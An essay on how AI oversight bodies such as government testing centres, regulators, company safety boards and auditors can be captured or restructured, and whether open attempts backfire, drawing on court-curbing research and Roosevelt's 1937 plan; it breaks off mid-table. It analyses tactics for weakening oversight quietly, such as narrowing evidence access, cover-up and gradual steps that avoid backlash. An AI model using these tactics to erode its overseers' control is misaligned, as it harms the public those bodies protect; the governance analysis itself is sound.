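# Capture and Restructuring of AI Oversight Bodies, and Whether Visible Attempts Backfire

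## What capture of an oversight body is, and what would count as backfiring

An oversight body is a regulator, court, testing centre, board or auditor whose job is to check a government or a company. Its usefulness depends on making decisions free of that party's control, but that party usually has some power over it. A legislature can rewrite a regulator's statute, a president can dismiss its head, and a chief executive can choose who sits on an internal safety committee. Restructuring is any change to a body's members, powers, money, reporting line or name. Capture is control or steady influence that makes the body serve the party it should check instead of its public purpose. A restructuring may or may not amount to capture.

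Some attempts are public, as when Franklin Roosevelt asked Congress in 1937 to let him add judges to the Supreme Court. Outsiders can see such an attempt, and who is behind it, while it is still going on. Quiet capture works through lobbying, staffing, delegation and dependence on the company's own information, so opponents have no single public act to oppose. If open attempts reliably provoke a reaction that leaves whoever made them worse off, publicity already gives oversight bodies considerable protection. If they do not, the protection has to come from law, money and structure.

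The question matters for artificial intelligence because few bodies can test or restrain frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general models. Most of these bodies are young and have weak legal protection. The US government's testing centre dates only from 2023, and the Commerce Department, which houses it, renamed it in 2025. Federal agencies also have a severe shortage of staff who know AI, according to a 2025 finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits them for Congress (cited in Dickinson 2026, *Law Proofing the Future*). An agency that loses such people cannot easily replace them.

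### The parts of independence

An oversight body's independence depends on six separate arrangements: who appoints its members, who can dismiss them, who funds it, who sets its mandate, who may see the evidence, and who decides on publication. Someone trying to capture the body can change one of these without changing the others.

*What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* (Caputo, 2024) uses the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, as a model. Its governors serve staggered 14-year terms, so a new president cannot quickly change the majority. They also have removal protection, meaning that by law they can be dismissed only for stated causes such as neglect of duty. The bank is funded by interest on government securities, so Congress cannot cut off its money through the annual budget. A president with direct control of the bank could be tempted to overstimulate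 the economy before every election, and these arrangements guard against that.

Caputo compares this with OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group as of October 2024. The group reviewed internal findings about dangerous model capabilities and advised the company's leadership. The chief executive appointed its members after consulting the board, membership rotated every year, and the governing document did not protect members from removal. The board could overrule the chief executive, but it learned about risks from people he had chosen. Caputo proposes board ratification of appointments, protection from removal, and a fund for safety work that does not depend on the company's growth.

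Each part can be weakened in a different way. Someone trying to capture the body can change its appointments by adding seats, shortening terms or waiting for vacancies. They can get around a removal protection by repealing it, stretching the meaning of "cause", or abolishing the post and creating a similar one. They can cut the budget, or replace secure funding with funding that must be requested each year. A mandate can also shrink without any change to the body itself. *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (Carpenter and Moss, 2014) describes how two federal bank regulators ruled in the 1990s and early 2000s that state mortgage laws did not apply to national banks and federal thrifts. Under this preemption, the displacement of state law by national law, state officials could keep their posts and budgets and still lose authority over a large group of lenders.

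Outsiders are least likely to notice interference with an oversight body's evidence or publications. A developer can delay access to a model, or provide a summary instead of the test records. A contract or a minister can require the body to get clearance before publishing its findings, and a critical report restrains nobody if it is never published. Firing a commissioner makes news the same day, but a narrower access agreement may go unnoticed for years. Someone who wants to capture the body but fears a reaction therefore has reason to start with its evidence and publications.

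AI oversight bodies differ in where their authority comes from, and so in who can take it away.

| Kind of body | Usual source of authority | Who can reshape it | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| State regulator | State statute | Legislature, governor, or Congress through preemption | California Privacy Protection Agency (data privacy) |
| Government testing centre | Departmental decision, plus agreements with developers | President or minister | The US Commerce Department's centre |
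| Nonprofit board | Company charter | Its own directors, under pressure from staff and investors | OpenAI's board in 2023 |
| Company review board | Internal policy | Chief executive or board | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group |
| Outside auditor | Contract or government licence | The paying company, or the licensing government | A private firm that tests models for a developer |

An oversight body with formal power can still be replaced after using it. OpenAI's nonprofit board had the legal right to dismiss the chief executive and did so in November 2023, but most of its members lost their seats within days.

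Auditors pose a separate problem because the company they audit usually pays them. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, propose that governments set the required outcomes, license private regulators to secure them, and require companies to hire one of those regulators. (Clark works at Anthropic, a frontier developer.) *Both eyes open* (2023), a paper defending the same idea, argues that even a powerful company would struggle to collude with most of the regulators in a crowded market, but a company needs the goodwill of only the one it hires. Carpenter and Moss describe banks that chose their market or legal form to fall under the least rigorous regulator. The proposal therefore depends on how well the government audits the private regulators it licenses.

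### Definitions of capture

The modern literature starts from Stigler's 1971 article *The theory of economic regulation*, which argued that regulation, as a rule, "is acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit". Stigler treated regulation as a product that industries bid for. Only the state can lawfully coerce, and an industry can ask it for four things: subsidies, barriers against new competitors, rules that favour or hinder related products, and fixed prices. He expected firms to prefer barriers over subsidies, because new competitors would share any subsidy. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines, had not approved a new trunk line since its creation in 1938. Industries tend to prevail over voters because each firm has a lot at stake, while each voter loses only a little and has little reason to find out.

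Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, admire Stigler's approach but consider his thesis overstated and his evidence thin. One of his tests compared truck weight limits across 48 states in the early 1930s. Limits were tighter in states where railways ran short hauls and so competed most directly with trucks, which he read as a sign of the railways' influence. But states with long hauls may have had looser limits simply because fewer people lived there to be put at risk by heavy trucks. The fact that an industry gains from a rule does not show that the industry obtained it. The theory also did not predict the deregulation of airlines and trucking that followed within about a decade.

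Economists had long criticised the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railway regulator, for favouring the railways. Stigler thought this criticism was useless, because the only way to get a different commission was to change the political support behind it. Anyone who tries to take over an oversight body, such as a president or a chief executive, also needs a supporting coalition, meaning the legislators, voters, staff, investors, firms or allies without whose backing the attempt cannot succeed.

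*Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviewed the theory and evidence that had accumulated since, including work on revolving doors (the movement of staff between regulator and industry), lobbying through information, coercive pressure, and influence over committees. It uses the term in two senses, which Dickinson quotes. In the broad sense, capture is any process through which special interests affect state intervention, including ordinary lobbying. In the narrow sense, regulated monopolies end up manipulating the agencies that should control them. Read literally, this excludes an industry with several competing firms, such as AI.

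Carpenter and Moss offer the most usable definition. Regulation is captured when the industry, by its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs it away from the public interest and toward the industry's interest. They ask anyone who alleges capture to give an account of the public interest that evidence or argument could refute, to show that policy moved away from that interest and toward the industry's, and to show that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

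Carpenter and Moss set a high standard for proving capture, and a famous letter shows why. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became attorney general, advised a railroad president "not to destroy the Commission, but to utilize it", because the commissioners would eventually adopt the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the industry captured its regulator. Carpenter and Moss point out that it records the prediction of one man with a stake in the outcome, and contains no evidence that the commissioners did as he expected. They accept that their standard will miss some real cases, but regard false alarms as the more common error.

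When an attempt at capture is open, intent and action are fairly easy to show, because the people behind it act in public and often give a reason. The public interest is harder to define. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggests deriving it from statutes that Congress has passed, the president has signed and the courts have upheld. For a company's board or safety committee, the nearest equivalent is the charter or policy that created it. This standard is weaker when the attempt involves rewriting the statute itself, because that also changes the standard used to judge the attempt.

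Capture also varies in degree and direction. Carpenter and Moss call capture weak if the public still does better with the regulation than without any, and strong if it does not. Stigler worried about firms that acquire rules to shut out rivals, and Dickinson, who opposes AI-specific regulation, has the same worry about large technology companies. In corrosive capture, firms instead get rules weakened or left unenforced. Carpenter and Moss judged that most complaints about capture in the decades before 2014 were of this kind. Groups other than the regulated firms can also capture a regulator. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists schools, health care, finance, lawyers and media companies among the groups whose interests AI threatens, and who might therefore want a central regulator on their side.

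### Control by a government, and the argument for it

These definitions deal mainly with industries, but they extend easily to bodies that check the government itself, such as a constitutional court. A government that takes control of the court has captured it. When a body checks companies, a president who replaces its members has gained control of it, but that doesn't settle whom the body will serve. If companies sought the change and the new members go easy on them, the companies have captured the body with the president's help. If the president uses the body to punish hostile firms and spare friendly ones, that is a different kind of abuse. If the new members carry out a policy the president campaigned on, the change may be neither capture nor abuse.

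The argument for elected control is serious because much of what an AI regulator decides is not technical. Hadfield and Clark observe that someone has to weigh the gains from AI against risks to health, jobs and political stability, and they hold that democratically accountable public bodies should make such choices. If no elected person can appoint, instruct or dismiss the official who makes them, citizens have no means of removing her.

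Independence can also protect an agency that has already been captured. Carpenter and Moss think deregulation is less likely to be capture when it results from elections than when a regulator initiates it, because corrosion inside an agency often follows from its growing independence of the legislature. If an industry has captured a well-protected agency, only elected officials can reverse that. They will do so by replacing people, rewriting the mandate or moving the work elsewhere, which are also the methods a hostile actor would use. In the United States, the argument for elected control also has constitutional backing. Caputo traces a trend against independent agencies from *Seila Law v. CFPB*, the 2020 case in which the Supreme Court held that the president may dismiss the head of the consumer finance regulator at will. On this view, officials who wield executive power answer to the president,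 who answers to the voters.

The argument is strong for policy choices, such as how much risk to accept in return for faster growth. It is weaker for findings of fact, because an election does not settle whether a model passed a safety test, and weakest where the official who restructures the body is the one under investigation. Carpenter and Moss refer to voters' approval in repeated elections, and a single victory gives less authority to undo a protection that several legislatures have left in place.

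Chief executives cannot simply apply the argument to their companies because, as Caputo argues, the executive branch still serves the public, while an AI company's pursuit of profit can conflict with the good of everyone else. Directors may have to answer to shareholders for how they run the firm, but a safety board exists largely to serve people who own no shares.

No single test separates legitimate restructuring from capture. A change is more likely to be legitimate if the law plainly allows it, and if it applies generally rather than coming just before an unwelcome decision. The best indicator is whether the body can still rule against the person who changed it.

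### Backlash and backfire

Backlash is organised opposition that the attempt itself causes. Backfire is an outcome in which the backlash leaves the attempter worse off than if it had not tried. Petitions, resignations and hostile editorials are evidence of backlash, and an attempter can sit through all of them and still come out ahead. Backfire involves a comparison with a course of events that never happened, so nobody can observe it directly. Four questions give separate readings of it:

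1. Did the attempter withdraw the move, or did someone block it?
2. Did the attempter lose supporters whose backing it needed?
3. Did the body end up stronger or weaker in members, powers, money and access to evidence?
4. Who controlled the body five years later, or, for a recent case, who controls it now?

An attempt to capture an oversight body can fail in one respect and succeed in another. Roosevelt lost his 1937 bill to enlarge the Supreme Court, yet within five years his own appointees filled most of its seats. A legislature may respond to an attempt by writing new protections into law, but after the experts who made the body worth protecting have left.

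An attempt that is blocked has failed, but the attempter may have lost little beyond the effort. To count as a backfire, the attempt must also have lost the attempter supporters it needed or left the body better able to resist, and the attempter must not have soon recovered the loss by other means. The loss of supporters is the hardest to establish, because presidents also lose allies in recessions and companies lose staff to better offers. It counts only where the people who left gave the attempt as their reason, or where the timing makes another reason unlikely. Who controls the body after five years is the strongest evidence, but it isn't yet available for the attempts of 2025 and 2026. For those, we know only who controls the body now, and one election or court ruling could change that.

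## Who punishes an open attack on an independent body: models and experiments

Most oversight bodies cannot force a government to leave them alone. Political scientists have studied this problem mainly through courts, which can strike down a law but depend on others to carry out the ruling. *Implementation, Public Support, and Transparency* (Vanberg 2004) illustrates it with a remark that President Andrew Jackson probably never made. After the Supreme Court ruled against the state of Georgia in a dispute over the Cherokee, Jackson supposedly said that the chief justice had made his decision, so let him enforce it. Governing majorities are obviously tempted to evade rulings they dislike, so the puzzle is why they often comply.

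### Why visibility might deter

Vanberg argues that voters protect the court. Suppose a constitutional court strikes down a tax rule that the governing parties want. The parties can comply, or they can evade the ruling by passing a replacement that changes very little. Evasion will turn some voters against the government, but only if they both respect the court and notice the evasion. The government therefore weighs what it would gain by evading against the chance that voters notice and the support it would then lose.

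Judges can make the same calculation. *Pushing boundaries*, a study of how courts and lawmakers anticipate each other, summarises Vanberg's evidence that Germany's Federal Constitutional Court restrains itself when the public is unlikely to notice non-compliance with its rulings. A court in that position has lost some of its independence even though nobody has changed its members, budget or powers.

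The model covers governments that ignore a court, but it extends naturally to governments that want to restructure one. *The Costs of Court Curbing* (Driscoll and Nelson, 2023) describes this as the usual explanation of why politicians leave respected courts alone. Public support works as a "shield" because an attack would lose politicians more votes than it is worth. An unpopular court lacks this protection, and publicity may even harm it. PoliSciData's *Scrutiny Weakens Courts?*, a summary of a formal model, describes how public awareness can create electoral pressure on a government to defy a court that voters dislike.

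Voters also have to act together. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, treats policing officials as a coordination problem among citizens. In his model, a ruler who needs the support of at least one of two groups seizes property from one of them. If both groups resist, the ruler falls. If only the injured group resists, its resistance fails and leaves it worse off. Each group will resist only if it expects the other to do so, and the ruler can make that less likely by sharing the proceeds with the group he spared. Weingast concludes that limits on officials last only where respecting them is in the officials' own interest. That requires citizens to agree on what counts as a violation and to expect one another to react.

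People agree more easily when the rule is clear. Everyone can see the breach on the day a president dismisses a commissioner whom the statute protects. But when an agency loses a tenth of its staff in each of four budgets in a row, reasonable people will disagree about whether anything improper has happened, and each potential opponent has a reason to wait for the others.

An independent court can help citizens coordinate by ruling that a violation has occurred. *The Efficacy of Judicial Review* (Driscoll, 2025) draws on survey experiments in the United States, Germany, Hungary and Poland. Courts that the public regards as independent can help citizens punish executives who break constitutional rules, while weak courts cannot. This suggests that capture gets easier as it proceeds, because once people stop believing that a court is independent, its objection to the government's next step will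 persuade fewer of them.

These models focus on citizens in general, while Eric Patashnik's *Countermobilization* (2023), a study of backlash in American policymaking, focuses on the policy and the people it hurts. Patashnik argues that policies provoke backlash when they impose losses, overreach, or challenge arrangements people are strongly attached to. By that standard, a young technical agency is in a weak position, because few citizens would lose anything they could identify if it closed, and few have had time to become attached to it.

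### How attempters dampen the reaction

The reaction also depends on what the attacker does to prevent it. *Justice Ignited* (Martin, 2016) studies actions that backfired on powerful organisations. In these cases, it was crucial that people saw the action as unjust and that audiences that mattered found out about it. General Motors spied on the safety campaigner Ralph Nader in 1965, and the exposure turned public opinion against carmakers and increased Nader's influence. Martin notes that companies frequently retaliate against critics, usually without much publicity.

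His clearest comparison comes from East Timor, which Indonesia occupied in 1975. Indonesian troops had committed many massacres there before they fired on a funeral procession in Dili in 1991. Western journalists witnessed the Dili shootings, and footage reached foreign audiences. International support for East Timor's independence then grew enormously, as it had not after the earlier massacres.

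Martin lists five tactics that reduce outrage, and in *When repression backfires* (2026) he pairs each with a counter-tactic. The middle column below illustrates how the tactics could apply to oversight bodies.

| Tactic | What it could look like against an oversight body | Counter-tactic |
|---|---|---|
| Cover-up | A developer narrows the body's access to test records in a confidential agreement | Expose the action |
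| Devaluation of the target | A minister calls the regulator's staff activists or incompetents | Vouch for the target |
| Reinterpretation | The government presents a purge as an efficiency measure | Explain why the action is unjust |
| Official channels | The company appoints an inquiry with narrow terms of reference | Mobilise supporters instead of relying on the inquiry |
| Intimidation and bribery | Members who object lose contracts, or receive better jobs elsewhere | Refuse, and expose the offer or threat |

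Restructuring usually goes through official channels from the start. A bill, a consultation or a reorganisation order looks like ordinary government, and sometimes it is. Martin points out that courts and commissions can take months or years, and public anger has often died down by then. An official who wins her case three years after her dismissal may find that her successor has already made the important decisions.

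Acting quickly also helps the attacker. Martin contrasts the American invasions of Panama, Grenada and Haiti, which were over before protest could build, with the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which followed months of public planning and debate. Similarly, a dismissal by letter is just as visible as a bill, but it doesn't give opponents the time to organise that they have while a bill is in committee.

Most of Martin's cases involve violence, and he chose many of them because they backfired. They are good evidence of how attackers try to limit outrage, but not of how often they succeed. Restructuring an agency also produces nothing as shocking as film of a massacre. Martin observes that these tactics for limiting outrage are harder to notice and document in slow injustices.

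### When an attempt pays

The models suggest a simple condition. An attempt pays, on average, if

G > q × r × L

where G is the gain from the attempt, q is the chance that people notice it and understand what it is, r is the chance that enough of them then react, and L is the loss to the attempter if they do. L includes the gain itself if opponents manage to block the move. Vanberg's transparency affects q, and Weingast's coordination problem affects r. Martin's tactics work on both: cover-up and reinterpretation lower q, while devaluation, official channels and intimidation mostly lower r.

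This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the arithmetic. A government that wants control of a regulator can replace all the members in one public act, or reach roughly the same position over several years through five smaller steps, such as leaving vacancies open, trimming the budget and narrowing access to evidence. The slow route is worth 30 units in total to the government, compared with 40 for the fast one, because control arrives later.

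| | One open attempt | Each of five gradual steps |
|---|---|---|
| Gain (G) | 40 | 6 |
| Chance of being noticed and understood (q) | 0.95 | 0.3 |
| Chance of a sufficient reaction (r) | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Loss if there is a reaction (L) | 150 | 50 |
| Expected loss (q × r × L) | 57 | 3 |
| Average result | −17 | +3 |

The open attempt is a bad bet, while the gradual one gains an average of 15 over the five steps. But the open attempt has only a 38 percent chance of provoking a sufficient reaction, so a government that makes it will usually get away with it. Observers may then conclude that open attempts carry little risk, although the result of one case is weak evidence of whether the attempt was wise.

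More publicity would barely affect the open attempt, because almost everyone notices it already. Its outcome depends on r, the chance of a reaction, and the attempt would become worthwhile if r fell from 40 percent to below about 28 percent. More publicity could, however, make the gradual attempt no longer worthwhile. If journalists or former staff connected the steps and raised q from 0.3 to 0.9, the expected loss from each step would rise from 3 to 9, which is more than its gain of 6.

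The condition leaves out some things that affect L and G. Some supporters may welcome an attack, which lowers L and can even turn it into a benefit. Driscoll and Nelson observe that several Democratic candidates for president in 2020 campaigned on changing the Supreme Court, which suggests that they did not expect to lose many votes over it. G can also depend on publicity. Nelson and Driscoll distinguish court-curbing, which limits what a court can do, from court-packing, which adds judges in the hope of friendlier rulings that people will still respect. Someone who packs a body wants to use its reputation. For example, a company that secretly controls its safety auditor gains a certificate that customers believe, but the certificate loses most of its value if they learn of the arrangement. A company that only wants to stop the auditor from interfering doesn't face this loss.

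### Attempts that leave no record

This reasoning makes the historical record hard to interpret. Politicians who foresee a ruinous reaction will seldom attack openly, and Martin notes that fear of a backfire sometimes deters repression. Deterred attacks don't appear in the record, so the open attempts that do appear come disproportionately from people who expected to succeed or who misjudged their position. Even if few of those attempts backfired, fear of a backfire could still be a strong deterrent.

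Other omissions bias the record in the opposite direction. Lists of attempts rarely include quiet capture or bodies that soften their decisions in advance, as Vanberg's German court did. Even public successes can be overlooked. *Judicial Independence and Court Curbing* (Versteeg, 2026) describes how Arizona enlarged its supreme court from five to seven members in 2016. The state's chief justice objected and Democrats accused the Republican governor of court-packing, but the governor signed the bill. A newspaper article that Versteeg cites reported that the judiciary would get money only if the court expanded. This episode is far less famous than Roosevelt's failed attempt in 1937, but it shows that an elected government can openly enlarge a court.

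Attacks on jurisdiction are even more common. Driscoll and Nelson cite Dawn Chutkow's count of 378 provisions in which Congress removed jurisdiction from the federal courts between 1943 and 2005. Some of these may have been routine or justified, so the count does not measure capture. But it suggests that a list of famous confrontations would miss most of the times politicians reduced a court's powers.

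A court's falling reputation may encourage politicians to attack it, and the attack may damage its reputation further. This makes it hard to tell from historical records alone how much of the damage came from the attack.

### What voters do in experiments

Experiments avoid part of this difficulty because the researcher decides at random which politicians attack the court. In August 2021, Driscoll and Nelson used the polling company YouGov to give a nationally representative sample of 2,000 Americans a short text about a senator. He either supported a plan to stop the Supreme Court from deciding cases on controversial issues such as abortion and school prayer, opposed the plan, or only issued a statement honouring the Court. Some respondents read that he belonged to their own party, some read that he belonged to the other party, and some read nothing about his party.

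Driscoll and Nelson measured support for the senator on a scale from 0 to 1. When respondents did not know his party, his support was 0.14 lower if he backed the plan than if he opposed it, and 0.19 lower than if he issued the statement. That is about half a standard deviation, a substantial effect for a few lines of text. The scale includes approval of the senator, willingness to campaign for him, voting intention and approval of the plan itself, so part of the drop may come from people who disliked the plan but would still vote for him.

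Respondents gave less support to a senator who attacked the Court than to one who defended it, whether he belonged to their own party or the other one, and the difference between the two penalties was not statistically significant. But party affected support more than the attack did. A senator who attacked the Court scored 0.42 if he was from the respondent's own party and 0.19 if he was from the other party.

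The penalty came mainly from a minority. Driscoll and Nelson divided respondents into thirds by how strongly they believed in the Court's legitimacy. Among the most committed third, the senator's penalty for attacking the Court rather than defending it was about 0.20. They found no evidence of a penalty in the other two-thirds. People like those in the committed third may make up a larger share of voters than of respondents, because people who hold the Court in high regard tend to follow politics closely, and those who follow politics closely are more likely to vote.

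Respondents also divided an imaginary $1,000 in donations between the senator, his challenger and a Senate race elsewhere, which shows how far they would go to remove someone they disapproved of. When they did not know the senator's party, they gave him $132 less if he attacked the Court than if he defended it, and gave his challenger $134 more. When he belonged to their own party, they gave him $104 less for attacking it, but only $29 of that went to the challenger and the rest went to the other race. Even the Court's strongest supporters did little to help defeat a senator of their own party. They withheld $264 from him but sent $237 of it to the race elsewhere.

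An earlier experiment by Driscoll and Nelson, in November 2019, more closely resembled a real election. They recruited 1,000 people through Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Each person saw 15 pairs of candidates, who differed on the courts and on issues such as gun control and tariffs, and chose one from each pair. When the candidates came from different parties, supporting curbs on the Court made a candidate about 4 percent less likely to be chosen. Belonging to the respondent's party made a candidate about 25 percent more likely to be chosen, and supporting background checks on gun buyers or protections for LGBT people against discrimination made a candidate 13 to 15 percent more likely to be chosen. In primaries, where both candidates came from the respondent's party, the penalty for supporting curbs on the Court rose to 6 percent. A penalty of this size could decide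 a close race, but half of the winners of open congressional seats take more than 60 percent of the vote.

Graham and Svolik (2020), in *Democracy in America?*, found similar results for a wider range of undemocratic acts. In August and September 2018, a nationally representative sample of 1,691 American voters made 21,604 choices between pairs of candidates for a state legislature. Some candidates took an undemocratic position, for example that a governor should ignore unfavourable rulings from judges appointed by the other party. Taking such a position reduced a candidate's vote share from 50 to 38.3 percent. In contests with the combinations of party and policy that voters usually face, the loss was only 3.5 percent.

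Few respondents abandoned their party's candidate for taking an undemocratic position. When both candidates respected democratic principles, 63.1 percent of respondents chose the one from their own party. When their own party's candidate took an undemocratic position, 54.8 percent still did, so about 13 percent of the party's supporters deserted. In an earlier survey, the vast majority of the same respondents had correctly rated these practices as undemocratic, so ignorance does not explain why so few deserted. In the terms of the condition above, q was high and r was low. Executive aggrandisement, the expansion of a chief executive's power, was among the breaches respondents punished least, and it is the category closest to taking over an oversight body. Respondents punished extramarital affairs and underpaid taxes more severely than any breach of democratic principle.

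Graham and Svolik found that centrist voters, who saw little difference between the candidates' policies, punished undemocratic positions about four times as heavily as voters with a strong preference for one candidate. They found a similar pattern in Montana's 2017 special election for the House of Representatives, where one of the main candidates assaulted a journalist on the eve of the vote. Absentee voters had already cast their ballots, so Graham and Svolik could compare them with people who voted on election day. Only moderate precincts punished the assault by voting across party lines, even though an assault on a reporter is much easier to understand than a change to a regulator's reporting line.

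Researchers disagree about how far the public defends courts on principle. Johnston and Bartels (2020), in *Curbing the Court*, argue that Americans seek to limit the Supreme Court's power when that suits their political aims, especially in polarised times. Driscoll and Nelson cite polling consistent with this view, in which supporters of the New Deal favoured Roosevelt's plan for the Court. But Engst and Gschwend, in *Citizens’ Commitment to Judicial Independence*, ran one experiment across Britain and eight European Union countries and found that even supporters of the government tended to reject reforms that would strengthen it at the courts' expense.

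These findings conflict less than they seem to. Engst and Gschwend asked people to judge a reform, and a voter can dislike a reform but still vote for the party behind it, as most partisans did in the American experiments. Opinion polls on a restructuring will therefore tend to exaggerate the electoral danger to the politician responsible.

### Courts compared with an agency

Courts are an unusually favourable case for the theory because people respect them. Driscoll and Nelson (2023), in *Are courts “different?”*, tested whether an agency has the same protection. In summer 2019, they told 1,586 Americans about a senator who wanted to do one of three things: stop the Supreme Court from deciding cases about accommodations for LGBT students, stop the Department of Education from regulating the same subject, or rename a post office after Benjamin Franklin.

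Support for the senator with the post office was 0.52 on a scale from 0 to 1. It was 0.07 lower if he targeted the department, and a further 0.06 lower if he targeted the Court. The drop for the department may have little to do with its powers, since some respondents will have objected to the effect on LGBT students. The comparison between the Court and the department is cleaner because the policy is the same in both.

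The Court's advantage over the department came mostly from people already opposed to the senator. Among respondents from the other party, attacking the Court reduced support for him by 0.10 more than attacking the department did. Among respondents from his own party, the difference was 0.03, which could easily be chance. On voting intention alone, Driscoll and Nelson found no difference, even for senators of the other party.

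The Department of Education is an ordinary executive department under a cabinet secretary, so the experiment does not show how voters would react to an attack on an independent regulator. It does suggest that agencies start with less public goodwill than the Supreme Court, since 65 percent of respondents approved of the Court's performance and 45 percent approved of the department's. None of these experiments involved an AI regulator. The Supreme Court experiments found penalties mainly among committed defenders, and a testing centre that most voters have never heard of would probably have even fewer of those than a large department.

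### Reactions that surveys miss

All these experiments tell respondents what the politician has done, which in effect sets q close to 1. Outside a survey, many voters never hear about a change to an oversight body, or hear about it only in the politician's own words. Driscoll and Nelson accept that their estimates may be upper bounds for two other reasons: survey experiments can overstate effects, and real voters have more considerations to weigh. The experiments also present a single act, usually a proposal, so they give no direct evidence on how people respond to a series of small changes.

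In another respect, surveys may underestimate the danger to whoever makes the attempt. They record what individuals say they would do alone, but people may act differently once they see others acting, as in the mass protests against the Israeli government's judicial plans in 2023. Legislators, judges and party donors can also stop an attempt long before an election, and public opinion may influence them indirectly. In *Can judicial review stop a lawless executive*, a Niskanen Center interview with Driscoll and a co-author, the co-author argues that opposition politicians are likely to consider public opinion when deciding how to respond to a government's treatment of a court ruling. A small shift in opinion could then matter more than its effect on votes implies.

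Voter surveys are least informative about companies. A chief executive who wants to replace a safety board depends on staff, investors and business partners, most of whom have far more to lose than a survey respondent. An engineer who resigns gives up her salary and perhaps valuable shares. An investor may object to the new board but still prefer it to a fall in the company's value, or may have wanted the old board gone anyway. But employees of a single company can talk to one another within hours, and a threat to leave by a few dozen key people may be enough to block the change. Employees can therefore solve Weingast's coordination problem much more easily than an electorate can, if they want to protect the oversight body.

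## Roosevelt's plan to enlarge the Supreme Court, 1937

Franklin Roosevelt's attempt to enlarge the Supreme Court followed two years in which the Court had struck down much of the New Deal, his programme of relief and economic regulation during the Depression. On one day in May 1935, which New Dealers called Black Monday, a unanimous Court struck down his recovery programme for industry and a debt relief law for farmers, and ruled in *Humphrey's Executor* that he had no authority to remove a member of the Federal Trade Commission. In 1936 the Court also rejected the main farm programme and a law regulating the coal industry (Cushman 2013). According to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Franklin Roosevelt Clashed with the Supreme Court*, the justices struck down more significant acts of Congress in this period than at any time before or since. In June 1936 five of them rejected New York's minimum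 wage for women, which suggested that the states could not regulate wages either.

No seat on the Court fell vacant during Roosevelt's first term, so he could not change it by appointing new justices. In November 1936 he won re-election in a landslide that left the Democrats with nearly five times as many senators and three times as many representatives as the Republicans. He had barely mentioned the Court during the campaign.

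### The bill and its stated purpose

On 5 February 1937, Roosevelt sent Congress a bill to add a judge for each federal judge who had reached 70, had served at least ten years and did not retire within six months. Six of the nine justices were over 70, so the Supreme Court could grow to 15. In the accompanying message, *Judicial Branch Reorganization Plan* (Roosevelt, 1937), he presented the bill as an administrative reform and complained that the courts had "insufficient personnel".

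The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Reorganization of the Federal Judiciary* (1937) later explained in detail why the bill was poorly suited to reducing court backlogs. Only 25 of the 237 federal judges were over 70, and the courts with the oldest judges had the best records for clearing cases. The number of new judges would depend on how many old ones refused to retire, not on a court's workload. Roosevelt could also appoint a man one month short of 70, who would then serve for ten years before the rule applied to him. The clearest sign of the bill's real purpose was that a judge's retirement would prevent the creation of an extra seat without reducing any backlog. The attorney general told the committee that if the justices thought six more members would harm the Supreme Court, they could avoid the additions by resigning.

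Roosevelt gave his actual reason in a radio address on 9 March, when he accused a majority of the justices of ruling on the wisdom of laws instead of their constitutionality. He had a serious argument for elected control, since voters had twice chosen him, the Constitution lets Congress decide how many justices there are, and Congress had changed the number before. The committee replied that none of the seven earlier changes was a precedent for adding justices to alter the Court's decisions. But it admitted that in 1866 Congress had cut the Court from ten seats to seven, probably to stop President Andrew Johnson from filling them.

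Changing his argument hurt Roosevelt because it made the first one look like a pretext. Braga (2019) argues in *The Other "Switch in Time"* that opponents won by turning a debate about efficiency into one about the rule of law. That gave lawyers more influence and labour unions less. The unions' support for the plan helped its opponents, who could cite it as evidence that Roosevelt was grabbing power.

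### From Hughes's letter to the Senate vote

Henry Ashurst, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Judiciary Committee, delayed the hearings. Opponents credited him with helping to defeat the bill, according to doc.surf's *Judicial Procedures Reform Bill of 1937*. The delay gave opponents time to organise and the Court time to act.

On 22 March, Senator Burton Wheeler read the committee a letter from Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes. Hughes denied that the Court was behind in its work and argued that adding justices would slow it down, because more of them would have to discuss and agree on each case. The League of Women Voters' *Franklin Roosevelt’s Court Packing Plan and Its Lessons for Today* describes the letter as part of a wave of opposition testimony. The letter was particularly damaging because Hughes knew the Court's workload better than anyone and, by addressing only the efficiency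 claim, avoided having to defend the Court's rulings.

A week later, in *West Coast Hotel v. Parrish*, the Court upheld a minimum wage for women in Washington state by five votes to four. Justice Owen Roberts, who had voted to strike down a similar New York law in 1936, was in the majority. On 12 April, in *NLRB v. Jones & Laughlin Steel*, the same five justices upheld the National Labor Relations Act, which protected workers' right to form unions. Supporters of the bill now found it harder to argue that the New Deal depended on new justices.

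On 18 May, Willis Van Devanter, one of the four most conservative justices, announced that he would retire. A law passed in March had made this easier by letting justices retire on full pay. The same day, the committee voted 10 to 8 against the bill, with seven Democrats in the majority. The Court upheld the Social Security Act six days later. In its report, published on 14 June, the committee called the bill "needless, futile and utterly dangerous", according to the Auckland Star's *Court Reforms* (1937).

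Democratic leaders had urged Roosevelt since February to accept two extra justices, and he had refused. By July he was backing a weaker bill that would let him add one justice a year. Its chances depended heavily on the Senate majority leader, Joseph Robinson, who had collected promises of support from colleagues and expected a seat on the Court himself. Robinson died on 14 July. On 22 July the Senate voted 70 to 20 to send the bill back to committee, which ended the plan. The original opposition was weaker than the margin suggests, because by then many senators who had supported Roosevelt just wanted the dispute to end.

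### What moved public opinion

Opinion polling was new in 1937, so this is one of the first political fights in which historians can compare events with a regular series of surveys. Caldeira (1987), in *Public Opinion and the U.S. Supreme Court*, analysed 18 Gallup polls taken between February and June 1937. He concluded that the justices' own actions and the mass media did much to shape opinion of the plan.

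Cushman (2002), in *Mr. Dooley and Mr. Gallup*, reexamined the same polls, including many that Gallup had not published. The table shows some of the results as percentages of everyone asked.

| Dates of poll | For | Against | No opinion | What had just happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–15 February | 41 | 44 | 16 | Roosevelt announced the plan |
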